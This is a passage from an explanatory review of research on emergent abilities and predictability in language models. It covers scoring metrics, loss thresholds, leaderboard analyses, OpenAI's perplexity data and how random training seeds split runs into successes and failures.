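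They next proved two results about what could bend the line. Multistep reasoning, which the 2022 survey and the Stanford paper had both offered as a reason for sudden jumps, bends it the other way. If a task needs several steps, the negative logarithm of the overall success rate is the sum of the negative logarithms of the steps' success rates. If these terms shrink at different speeds, the fast-improving steps soon contribute almost nothing, and overall progress slows to the pace of the slowest step. The line stays straight only if all the steps improve at the same rate.

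The other result concerns a model with several circuits, or internal mechanisms, each of which can do the task. If the model always succeeds at the rate of its best circuit, its curve follows whichever circuit's line is lowest at each size. A circuit that starts well but improves slowly determines the curve at first, until one that starts badly but improves fast overtakes it. The curve bends downward where the two lines cross, and it can bend only in that direction because it is the lower edge of a set of straight lines.

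The table applies both results to invented numbers. In the two-step task, the terms for the two steps start at 30 and 1 and shrink by factors of 5 and 1.25 with each tenfold increase in model size. In the two-circuit task, the terms start at 60 and 6 and shrink by the same factors. The forecasts extend a straight line through the two smallest models.

| Relative size | Two steps: actual | Two steps: forecast | Two circuits: actual | Two circuits: forecast |
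|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | | 0.2% | |
| 10 | 0.1% | | 0.8% | |
| 100 | 16% | 23% | 9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 47% | 72% | 62% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 93% | 91% | 9% |

On a plot of ordinary accuracy, the two-step task looks like a textbook case of emergence because accuracy appears to be zero at the two smallest sizes and then climbs steeply. On the log-log plot, progress slows throughout, so extrapolating a straight line would overestimate the accuracy of larger models. The Stanford group can therefore be right that multiplying steps makes accuracy look sharp, and Hu's group right that it makes progress decelerate, because they are describing accuracy on different axes. The two-circuit task is more worrying because its first two points suggest that models will hardly ever succeed at it, and the forecast for the largest model is off by a factor of ten.

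How often real models behave like the right-hand columns is unknown. Hu and colleagues found that a softened two-circuit curve fit their in-context tasks better than a straight line. But the curve has twice as many adjustable constants, and with so few points a better fit was nearly certain. They call their own check of the hypothesis superficial. Evidence about circuits has to come from looking inside models, as other researchers have done. The proof does give a reason for caution that more sampling cannot remove, because a mechanism that is still far worse than the best one does not affect the success rate.

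### What the wrong options do

PassUntil does not help with multiple-choice questions, which made up a large part of the 2022 evidence. In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer, both coauthors from the mirage paper and several new collaborators asked why scores on these questions are so much harder to predict than loss.

They tested five families of open models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and sets of school science and common-sense questions. For most families they used many snapshots saved during training, so training compute varied both with model size and with how far training had gone. For each question, they measured the correlation between a model's score and its training compute. A correlation of 1 means that more compute always goes with a higher score, 0 means that there is no relation, and −1 means that more compute always goes with a lower score. They then traced the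 score through the calculation that turns it into a grade.

The calculation begins with the log-probability of the correct option. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 with this measure, in every model family studied. Converting the logarithm into a probability did not change the rank order of the models, so the rank correlation stayed the same. The evaluator then rescales the probabilities of the listed options to add up to 1, and after this step only about 40% of questions were above 0.75. Converting the result to a Brier score made little or no difference, while converting it to accuracy weakened the relation further. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

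The score can worsen even when the right answer becomes more probable, because the evaluator rescales the probabilities of all the options, including the wrong ones. In the example of Australia's capital, the small model gave Canberra a probability of 0.07, Sydney 0.08, Melbourne 0.03 and Perth 0.02. Suppose a larger model gives them 0.14, 0.24, 0.04 and 0.03. The probability of the right answer has doubled, and the loss on that answer has fallen from 2.66 to 1.97. But the larger model is also better at identifying that the question calls for a famous Australian city, and Sydney's probability has risen even more. Canberra's share of the four options drops from 35% to 31%, the Brier score worsens from 0.615 to 0.77, and the grade remains 0.

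Schaeffer and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute increases. But for any given probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. They suggest that forecasters fit a separate trend to each wrong option on each question, and leave open whether those trends would extrapolate.

The mirage paper's rescoring of LaMDA in 2023 had encouraged evaluators to treat a continuous metric as the remedy for unpredictability. The later experiments revise that advice by showing that the Brier score, though continuous, can still track compute poorly because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options. Even when the average Brier score changes smoothly with scale, small models' scores may not predict a large model's.

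Correlation with compute is an imperfect measure of predictability. For example, if every model answers a question correctly, the score is perfectly predictable but doesn't correlate with compute. This may explain some of the further decline at the accuracy stage, where each score is 0 or 1, but not the large fall from 90% to 40%, which happens while the scores are still continuous.

### Forecasting by fine-tuning

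Snell and colleagues proposed another approach in 2024, which also works on multiple-choice tests. They noticed that fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of a particular task, moves the point of emergence toward smaller models. A model that guesses when it sees a few examples in the prompt may do well after fine-tuning on a few thousand. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data, fitted a function to how the point of emergence moved, and extrapolated to no fine-tuning to forecast the scale at which an ordinary model will start to do better than chance.

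They tested the method on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times more compute would have the ability. This tests emergence more directly than Hu's work, because the forecasters started from models at chance and had to predict when performance would rise above it. But fourfold is a short range, less than the sixfold margin in Anthropic's original safety policy and far less than the 13-fold gap between GPT-3's two largest models. The method also needs training examples, so it can only forecast abilities that somebody has already thought of and collected data for.

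### Smooth totals and single tasks

Schaeffer and colleagues note that other researchers had found clearer trends in averages over dozens of varied benchmarks than in any one task. To see why, suppose each of 50 tasks jumps from 0% to 100% at a different model size, and the jumps are spread evenly over a thousandfold range of scale. The average then rises in steps of two percentage points. From the first half of the curve, a forecaster can predict with some confidence that a tenfold larger model will master about 17 more tasks, but not which ones. That total may be enough for planning a budget, but it is nearly useless to somebody worried about one dangerous ability.

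Aggregate measures can also depart from their past trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. According to Epoch AI, which compiles it, the best score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change came around when developers began to produce reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Growth in METR's measure of task length also sped up that year, by about 40%. Epoch AI compared four such aggregate measures and found that all but WeirdML accelerated. WeirdML is a set of unusual programming problems that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions.

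In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, since the pace of Anthropic's models did not change that year and doubled in a similar way only in late 2025. If so, each company sped up once, and the industry's trend changed when the leading company sped up. A forecaster who extrapolated Anthropic's scores in the summer of 2025 would have seen a steady trend and no sign of the coming change.

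### Does the loss stay on trend?

Forecasts that start from the loss assume that the next model's loss will follow a trend. That trend can be loss against scale for models that share a training recipe, which is what scaling laws describe, or loss against time for whatever models a company releases.

The first held up in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where the losses of the two largest models spiked during training but still ended up on the line. The second failed in 2026. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reported the losses of 13 of the company's base models after pretraining, measured on text from its own codebase. According to a discussion quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a set of online notes, OpenAI's researchers favor this test because they know the models have not trained on that text. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, who found the sevenfold change of pace, plotted the losses by release date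 and fitted two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Extending the old line would have predicted a fall in loss of about 0.017 over the following nine months. The new line gives a fall of 0.117, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

The points before the break are also odd. Mowshowitz observes that the loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, though the later model was far more capable. He infers that OpenAI's progress in this period came almost entirely from post-training, the stages after pretraining, and from the move to reasoning models. He also reports doubts about the measurements. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the graph may not correct for this. OpenAI concedes that the test text is a small sample, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this,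 and a tokenizer change seems unlikely to account for a sevenfold difference.

A more ordinary explanation comes from gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread. It holds that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and released the accumulated research in one model around March 2026, with computing power to spare for further increases. gw presents this as the hypothesis that alternatives must improve on, not as established fact. It fits both the flat stretch and the drop, and it would leave the scaling law unchanged. The line over time would be flat while a company trained no larger base model for two years, and steep once it trained several in a row.

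Changes to the training recipe also change the loss a model reaches at a given scale. Patel and Han trained small models with the public recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared their benchmark scores at equal compute. Better data was worth a 12-fold increase in compute, and better model design was worth a 3.7-fold increase. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), an AI company's account of its own methods, reports matching DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model, with about 50 times less compute, or about half of what OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-3. A forecaster who knew the scaling law for last year's recipe and the budget for next year's model could still misjudge that model's effective scale by a factor of 50.

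The loss comes from pretraining and doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Kaplan points out, so even an exact forecast of the loss would miss any capability gained later. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, respectively. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that the Epoch index for open-weight reasoning models rises about half as fast at a fixed loss as it does at the open-weight frontier, with a range from 35% to 75%. He isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models. If it does, a forecast based only on the loss would miss about half of their progress.

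The floor of the loss is also unknown, which is one of four difficulties that Pachocki himself lists, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Forecasts depend heavily on where the floor is. According to overfeed.news' summary, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's losses were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and the company expects more transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. If the loss follows the exponent of 0.16 that Henighan and colleagues fitted for mathematics problems, going from 0.76 to 0.68 takes a model twice as large with a floor of zero, but ten times as large with a floor of 0.5.

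Even a forecaster who knew the floor would not know what the model at 0.68 will be able to do. The drop in loss from GPT-3.5 to the mathematics model raises the typical probability of the correct token from about 37% to 47%, if the logarithms are natural ones, but those percentages don't show whether a model can prove theorems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which height on it. An OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4.5* had made the same point more cheerfully, saying that the company can predict the test loss and that a lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways."

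## Emergence as a threshold in training loss

Researchers can check afterwards at what loss each ability appeared, even if nobody can predict which abilities a model will have at a given loss. They do this by plotting performance against training loss, instead of against parameters or training compute as the 2022 survey did. Most of the dispute has been about how to measure performance, on the vertical axis, but researchers also choose what to measure on the horizontal axis.

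### Choosing the horizontal axis

OpenAI plotted its models' losses against their release dates. Raschka welcomed the graph but wanted to see the same plot against training compute. Other graphs use parameters or training tokens, and the scale can be linear or logarithmic. Barak's description of emergence on the blog Windows on Theory, for example, assumes a logarithmic scale for compute.

The critics who blamed the logarithmic axis for the jump were right that it can produce one. Suppose accuracy is proportional to size, so that models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters solve 0.5%, 5% and 50% of the problems. These points form a straight line if size is plotted on a linear axis, but a flat stretch followed by a spike if it is plotted on a logarithmic one.

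The spike in Wei's plot remained on a linear axis, but GPT-3's results on three-digit addition show why neither side could win this argument. Accuracy was about 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. On a logarithmic axis, the steepest rise is between the two larger models, where accuracy rose by about 64 points per tenfold increase in size, compared with 21 between the two smaller ones. On a linear axis, the steepest rise is between the two smaller models, where accuracy rose by 1 point per billion parameters, compared with 0.44 between the two larger ones.

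A flat stretch at chance is harder to attribute to the choice of axis, because rescaling the axis leaves it flat. Wei relies on this flatness when he answers the objection that enough intermediate models would make any curve smooth. He accepts that they might, but says that performance would still be flat up to some size and then start to rise, and that the rise could not be predicted from the flat points. He contrasts GPT-4's loss on some evaluations, which can be predicted from models with about a thousandth of the compute, with behaviors that cannot be predicted even from models with half the compute.

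Plotting models by loss instead of parameter count can change their order, whereas switching between linear and logarithmic scales does not. This is because a small model trained on a lot of text can reach a lower loss than a large model trained on little. For example, LLaMA with 13 billion parameters beats GPT-3 with 175 billion on MMLU, though it took less compute to train. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) attributed this to LLaMA's larger and better-filtered training data. They concluded that loss is a better measure of how much a model has learned than size or compute, and tested whether loss also tracks what the model can do.

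### One curve for every model size

The researchers, from Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI, trained more than 30 models with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. All the models had the same architecture, tokenizer and mixture of English and Chinese training text. The three main models had 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. The researchers saved and tested a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch on 33 to 500 billion tokens.

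The twelve tests cover six kinds of task, each in English and Chinese: trivia questions, choosing the most likely continuation of a situation, reading comprehension, working out what a pronoun refers to, exam questions, and math word problems.

When the researchers plotted scores against training loss, models of different sizes fell on the same curve. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for a long time scored about the same as a larger model that had reached the same loss sooner. Models with the same training loss could have scored differently, because training loss is an average over every token in every document, and losses vary between documents. A model's chance of giving a particular answer depends on its loss on that answer.

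On eight of the tests, scores improved from the beginning. The other four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the math problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of them. On these, the models did no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the correct token, and then scores climbed.

In the 2022 survey, models with around 10 billion parameters or fewer averaged no better than chance on MMLU. Here even the 1.5-billion-parameter model rose above chance once its loss was low enough, which is evidence against the idea that only large models have such abilities.

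The evidence for the threshold comes mainly from three training runs. All 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four tests, which fits the pattern but doesn't show where the rise begins. The four tests are also really two, each given in two languages. Du and colleagues found the same link between loss and performance in LLaMA, using points read off the graphs in its original paper, but those graphs cover question answering and commonsense reasoning, not the exam and math tests. The largest LLaMA model also did worse than smaller ones at the same loss early in training, perhaps because its makers had smoothed the curves.

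### A definition by loss

Du and colleagues propose that an ability is emergent if models with higher pretraining loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. Their formula for performance on such an ability is:

Performance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

Here L is the pretraining loss, η is the threshold, and f(L) rises as L falls. They rescale scores so that guessing earns 0. To explain the curves in the 2022 survey, they combine this formula with the scaling law of Henighan and colleagues, L = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α. Performance then leaves zero at a critical number of parameters:

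N = N₀ × (η − L∞)^(−1/α)

With the constants that Henighan and colleagues fitted for mathematics problems, a model needs 142 million parameters to gain an ability with a loss threshold of 0.50, 710 million for a threshold of 0.45, and 6.3 billion for a threshold of 0.40. An ability with a threshold at or below the floor of 0.28 is out of reach at any size. A small error in the threshold therefore causes a large error in the predicted model size.

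The definition makes emergence more predictable than Du and colleagues acknowledge. They still claim that nobody can forecast an emergent ability by extrapolating from models with higher loss. But if the threshold is the same at every size, a developer can find it by training a small model for a long time, then use the scaling law to forecast when a large model will cross it. The full training run of the 1.5-billion-parameter model used about an eighteenth as much compute as that of the 32-billion-parameter model. Du and colleagues did not try such a forecast.

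Linzen's objection to the 2022 definition applies here too. An untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over the 65,000 tokens in Du's tokenizer has a loss of about 11 and fails every test, including the eight on which scores improved from the start. Every ability is absent at a high enough loss, so which abilities count as emergent depends on where the plot begins.

The formula also allows two different curves. If f starts well above zero, performance jumps at the threshold. If f starts at zero, the curve has a kink, where the slope changes suddenly but the score does not. Du and colleagues report that scores "gradually" climb after the threshold, which describes a kink, but Berti and colleagues, summarizing the same experiment, write that performance "abruptly improved". Because the loss falls smoothly as models get larger, a score that climbs gradually as the loss falls also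 climbs gradually with model size. The loss threshold can therefore explain why the 2022 curves were flat for so long, but not why some of them then rose so steeply.

### What a falling Brier score can mean

After rescoring LaMDA with the Brier score, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had argued that multiple-choice grade could produce a flat stretch by itself. Du and colleagues reply that a model can lower its Brier score just by hedging, and they calculate by how much.

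Their argument starts with models that ignore the question. On a test with four options, where each letter is correct equally often, a model that always gives A a probability of 1 has a Brier score of 0 when the answer is A and 2 when it isn't, for an average of 1.5. A model that always gives each option 0.25 scores 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75 on every question. The second model's average is half the first's, though neither has learned anything about the answers.

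More generally, a model that gives the same four probabilities on every question has an average score of 0.5 plus the sum of their squares. That sum is smallest when the probabilities are equal, so the best score such a model can get is 0.75. Its score can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 if it spreads its probability more evenly across the four answers.

The table adds two hypothetical models that do better than chance. The first assigns a probability of 0.4 to its top option and 0.2 to each of the others, and its top option is right 40% of the time. The second always assigns a probability of 1 to one option and is right 60% of the time.

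| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Average probability of correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always certain of A | 25% | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.7 for A, 0.1 for each other option | 25% | 1.02 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.25 for each option | 25% | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Cautious, some knowledge | 40% | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Overconfident, more knowledge | 60% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Across the first three rows, the Brier score improves greatly and smoothly, although the model gains no skill. Going from there to 40% accuracy is a real gain, but it lowers the score by only 0.03. A plot of the Brier score would show a long decline that levels off just as the model begins to learn the subject.

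The last row shows that a score above 0.75 doesn't prove that a model has no skill. Evaluators also have to look at the accuracy or the probability of the correct option. That probability is the most useful of the three measures for this dispute because it is continuous and, as the table shows, a model that ignores the question gets 0.25 on average, whether it is confident or cautious.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with both continuous metrics. Like accuracy, the probability of the correct option began to improve only when the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score also fell before then, but while the loss was above the threshold, the score was no better than the 0.75 that uniform guessing gives.

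They apply the same reasoning to the four LaMDA tasks in the Stanford paper. They think the smallest model's score on one of them, a test of Swahili proverbs, is too low unless the Stanford group divided the Brier score by the number of options. If it did, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the one with four and 0.16 on the one with five, and only the largest LaMDA model would beat these baselines. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models becoming less overconfident. The correction depends on a guess about how the Stanford group computed its scores, but the general point about the baseline doesn't.

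### How much of the threshold survives

There is a fairly good case that the scoring rule doesn't cause the flat stretch on MMLU and C-Eval. Small test size doesn't cause it either, at least on MMLU. Random guessing on MMLU's 14,042 questions scores between about 24.3% and 25.7% in 95% of attempts, so even an improvement of one percentage point would probably show. C-Eval has 1,346 questions, so an improvement of less than about two points would not show.

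Du and colleagues didn't rescore GSM8K or its Chinese version. The Stanford argument is strongest on these tests, because a math word problem usually takes several steps and exact match scores only the final answer. Their paper's statistics hint at hidden progress on both tests. They include rank correlations, which measure how consistently a score rises as the loss falls, regardless of the size of the gains. A perfectly consistent relation has a rank correlation of −1.

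| Test | Rank correlation with loss | Pattern reported |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | −0.996 | improves from the start |
| RACE | −0.977 | improves from the start |
| CLUEWSC | −0.947 | improves from the start |
| GSM8K | −0.975 | flat, then improves |
| GSM8K-Chinese | −0.948 | flat, then improves |
| C-Eval | −0.831 | flat, then improves |
| MMLU | −0.804 | flat, then improves |

If scores only fluctuate at random on the flat stretch, the rank correlation should be weaker, and on MMLU and C-Eval it is. On the two math tests it is about as strong as on RACE and CLUEWSC, which improved from the start. Either few of the saved copies fall on the flat stretch, or accuracy was already rising there by amounts too small to see on the graph. Giving partial credit for intermediate steps, or sampling many answers per problem, would help distinguish these explanations.

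A flat stretch can also result from the test's format. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank showed in 2024 that models score lower when a test makes demands beyond the ability it is meant to measure, and that the effect is largest for small models with less training. When asked for the capital of Australia, for example, a model might find "Canberra" the likeliest continuation but be unable to connect it with the letter B. If the test asks for a letter, the model will score no better than if it were guessing. On a four-option question, the probability of the correct letter would also stay at 0.25, so a continuous metric wouldn't reveal the problem.

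One of Du's results counts against this explanation. RACE, a reading comprehension test, also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, yet scores on it rose from the start. Du and colleagues think this is because RACE is easier, since it supplies the article that contains the answer, while MMLU requires the model to know the subject. That explanation seems more likely, but the two tests differ in subject matter as well as difficulty. A better test would give the same models the same MMLU questions twice, once asking for a letter and once comparing the probabilities of the full text of each answer.

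The threshold's value is also specific to this experiment, since a loss of 2.2 means something different with another tokenizer or training text. Du and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing all models on one public text with a correction for vocabulary size. They also cite Shin's group, which found that when the training text changes, a lower loss doesn't always mean better learning from examples in the prompt.

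### Thousands of models on a leaderboard

In 2025 Sun and Wang instead studied many models whose training they did not control. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang argued that evidence for sharp jumps came from a handful of flagship models. They used two snapshots of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. One covers 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The other covers 4,569 models on six harder benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics.

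None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. Performance changed continuously with the number of parameters, often in waves or U-shapes. Gains became unpredictable beyond about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. On three of the harder benchmarks, scores declined among the largest models. Sun and Wang call the pattern "gradual emergent abilities".

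The result is good evidence against a universal critical size, but weaker evidence against jumps in individual model families. Sun and Wang used generalized additive mixed models, which fit smooth curves that can be steep but can't have breaks. Pooling many training recipes also blurs sudden changes. If three recipes each jump from 30% to 60% on a benchmark, one at 2 billion parameters, one at 7 billion and one at 20 billion, their average rises in three steps of 10 points. Sun and Wang allowed for differences in architecture, but models with the same architecture can still differ in their training data.

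Du's models and the leaderboard conflict less than they appear to. In both, performance improves gradually once a model is above chance. They could differ on whether performance is flat before that point, but the leaderboard probably has few models at chance, because people seldom submit models that can't beat guessing to a public ranking. The leaderboard also plots performance against parameters, so a shared loss threshold would appear at a different parameter count for each training recipe.

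### Newer tests of the link with loss

The strong form of the claim by Du and colleagues is that two models with the same loss have the same abilities, but they established this only for models that share a training recipe. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Elhady's group in which two models had equal perplexity but very different abilities after a change in the kind of text involved. They also describe work by Gu and colleagues from the same year that helps explain how this can happen.

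Gu's group mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. The models learned the biographies only when they made up more than a critical share of the mixture. Below that share, the models memorized essentially none of them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. A similar transition occurred with model size. Both transitions also appeared in the loss on held-out data, so harsh scoring can't explain them.

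The average training loss may barely change when a model gets much better at one kind of text. Suppose biographies are 1% of the tokens and the loss on them drops from 3.0 to 0.5 while nothing else improves. The overall loss falls by only 0.025. Two models' losses could differ by that little even though only one model has learned the biographies.

Ivanov carried out something close to the common test that Du and colleagues had suggested. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, and measured the losses of their base models on text that appeared after all of them had finished training, correcting for their tokenizers. The type of text, whether code, web pages or a miscellaneous mixture, made little difference. A linear formula using the loss and the release date explained 90% of the variation in the models' scores on the Epoch index.

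The loss thus remains informative across companies and training recipes when everyone uses the same text. But the formula also needed the release date, and the index averages many benchmarks, so the good fit can't show whether any single ability has a threshold. Ivanov adds that a model that never outputs the letter Z would have an infinite loss but could still be arbitrarily capable, which suggests that a developer could make a model's loss understate its abilities.

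Much like Du's definition, OpenAI's proposal to compare developers by loss treats loss as the scale on which new abilities appear. According to 杨's Chinese-language account, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (2026), Pachocki links GPT-3.5's loss with fluent conversation, GPT-4's with effective chain-of-thought reasoning, and losses below 0.8 with major advances in cybersecurity and higher mathematics.

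These levels describe one company's models in order of release, and nobody has published the intermediate scores that would show whether each ability was at chance before its level. By Du's definition, an ability that GPT-5.2 had and GPT-4 lacked wouldn't count as emergent, because the two models had about the same pretraining loss. Mowshowitz thinks the numbers are most useful at first for tracking models within one family, which is also where Du's evidence is strongest.

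Pachocki wants developers to agree on a training loss that none of them will go below until they reach safety milestones, such as better tools for monitoring a model's reasoning. To set that limit by Du's method, they would need to know the threshold for each dangerous ability. Finding a threshold requires a test of the ability and a model that already has it. According to 杨, nobody yet has a way to test for the abilities that OpenAI expects next.

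## Emergence as chance across training runs

If an ability appears at a threshold, whether in loss or in model size, two models trained in the same way should gain it at the same point. The curves in the 2022 survey can't test this because they mostly show one trained model per size. If the outcome of training depends partly on the random seed, some of the difference between neighboring points on a curve is due to chance. A jump may then mean only that one run happened to fail and the next happened to succeed.

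### How luck can look like scale

Suppose a model scores 90% on a test of a skill if it learns the skill in training and 5% if it doesn't, and that larger models are more likely to learn it. In the table, two laboratories each train one model at each of six sizes.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (smallest) | 5% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
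| 2 | 20% | 22% | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| 3 | 40% | 39% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 56% | 90% | 5% | 90% |
| 5 | 80% | 73% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 6 (largest) | 95% | 86% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The average over many runs rises by 13 to 17 points at every step, while the most common score jumps from 5% to 90% between sizes 3 and 4. Laboratory A would report an ability that emerged at size 5, and laboratory B would report a curve that rises, collapses and recovers. Neither result is unusual with one run per size. There is a 55% chance of a single clean jump, which can come at any step, and a 44% chance that the score drops at least once as size increases.

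Neither laboratory would find out that one run in 20 succeeds at the smallest size. A laboratory would have to train 59 models of that size to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. More test questions wouldn't help, and neither would sampling 100,000 answers per question, as Hu and colleagues did. Both measure how often one model succeeds, not how often training produces a model that can.

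### Hundreds of runs at every size

Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard looked for this pattern in transformers small enough to train hundreds of times. They posted their paper, *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, in 2025 and revised it in 2026.

In their counting task, the model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and must write every number from one to the other. The researchers trained the models on counts of up to 30 numbers and tested them on counts of 60. In the addition task, they trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on numbers of 40 digits. The model wrote each answer from the last digit to the first, with markers to show which digits line up. At each model size, they trained models from 250 random seeds for counting and 200 for addition. They varied the size by adding layers or widening them.

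There was already some evidence that the results of such tests depend on chance. *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024) reported that transformers could add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, but that accuracy varied greatly between random seeds.

With the same data and settings, Zhao's counting models produced both kinds of scaling curve. The runs labelled seed 93 did badly up to a certain size and then jumped, while those labelled seed 205 improved steadily. The researchers picked these seeds because they had the highest breakthroughness and the highest linearity, respectively, so the pair shows how much curves can differ but not how often they differ that much. A seed produces unrelated starting values in models of different sizes, so the runs labelled seed 93 are an arbitrary set with one run per size, like the models of laboratory A.

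The curves differ because the results at many sizes are bimodal, with one cluster of runs that can handle the longer inputs and another of runs that can't. On addition, the most common accuracy jumps at a certain size, but the average over all runs rises more gradually. The share of runs that score above 20% also rises gradually, and so does the average score of those runs, except between two and three layers.

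### Clusters without a cutoff

These accuracies are measured by exact match, so the mirage argument could apply to them. The runs might differ only in degree, with the scoring rule dividing them into passes and failures.

To check this, Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the largest loss on any of its tokens and averaged the scores over the test problems. The largest loss is a natural smooth counterpart of exact match, which counts an answer as wrong if any digit is wrong. Averaging the loss over tokens would hide a single mistake. If 39 digits of an answer have a loss of 0.01 and one has a loss of 5, the average is only 0.13.

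Scoring by the largest token loss involves no cutoff. If the loss on every token changes by at most some small amount, the largest loss also changes by at most that amount, even if a different token becomes the worst. Two runs with nearly identical losses on every token therefore get nearly identical scores, whereas exact match can give one of them 1 and the other 0. On addition, the runs still formed two clusters when scored by largest loss.

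This reasoning rules out a cutoff, but a continuous score can still compress some differences and stretch others. Suppose five runs give the correct digit odds of 1 to 100, 1 to 10, even, 10 to 1 and 100 to 1, each ten times better than the last. The probabilities are 0.01, 0.09, 0.50, 0.91 and 0.99, so four of the five fall near the ends of the scale. The researchers also plotted the smallest probability of any token, and clusters on that plot are therefore weaker evidence. The losses for the same five runs are 4.6, 2.4, 0.69, 0.10 and 0.01, so only the good runs fall close together. We would therefore expect the loss to group successes tightly, but not failures. The failures form a clearer group on addition than on counting, where they spread into a broad hump, so addition is better evidence that the two clusters are real.

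### Resetting a language model 80 times

Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers started from two trained models in Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. For each run, they replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, then continued to train the whole model on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They did 80 runs per mixture with the smaller model and, according to the appendix, 20 with the larger one.

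When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the small models scored near 0% on MMLU. At 10%, they split into one cluster near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around the random baseline or better. The larger model already did so at 10%.

Guessing earns 25% on this test, so for a model to score near 0%, the scoring must have required it to produce a valid answer by itself. Zhao and colleagues interpret the lower cluster as models that had failed to relearn the answer format.

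The clusters remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the loss on MMLU. For the 10% mixture they used Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far the results depart from the closest single-peaked distribution. A single-peaked distribution would produce a departure this large less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). The loss also revealed clusters that accuracy had hidden, particularly among the small models trained on 5% MMLU, most of which had scored near zero. The mirage argument would lead one to expect the loss to show less clustering than accuracy. The training loss of the 80 runs had one smooth peak, so a developer who watched only the training loss would have had little reason to suspect that only some runs had learned the format.

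A third experiment tested whether models learned how to form English questions. To turn "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into a question, a speaker moves the main verb's "does" to the front. A model could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary verb comes first, which produces nonsense here but works on simpler sentences. The training questions fitted both rules, but the test questions fitted only the correct one. Of 80 models with three layers, most scored around 70% and few reached 100%. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models applied a rule consistently, but the seed still determined which rule they learned.

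### A probability that changes with scale

These experiments support a definition of emergence that applies to training runs instead of sizes. Above some minimum capacity, a run either acquires the skill or doesn't, and the chance that it does changes with scale. The average score at any size is then

average score = P × S + (1 − P) × F

where P is the share of successful runs, S is their average score and F is the average score of the failed ones. The average can rise because more runs succeed or because the successful runs get better.

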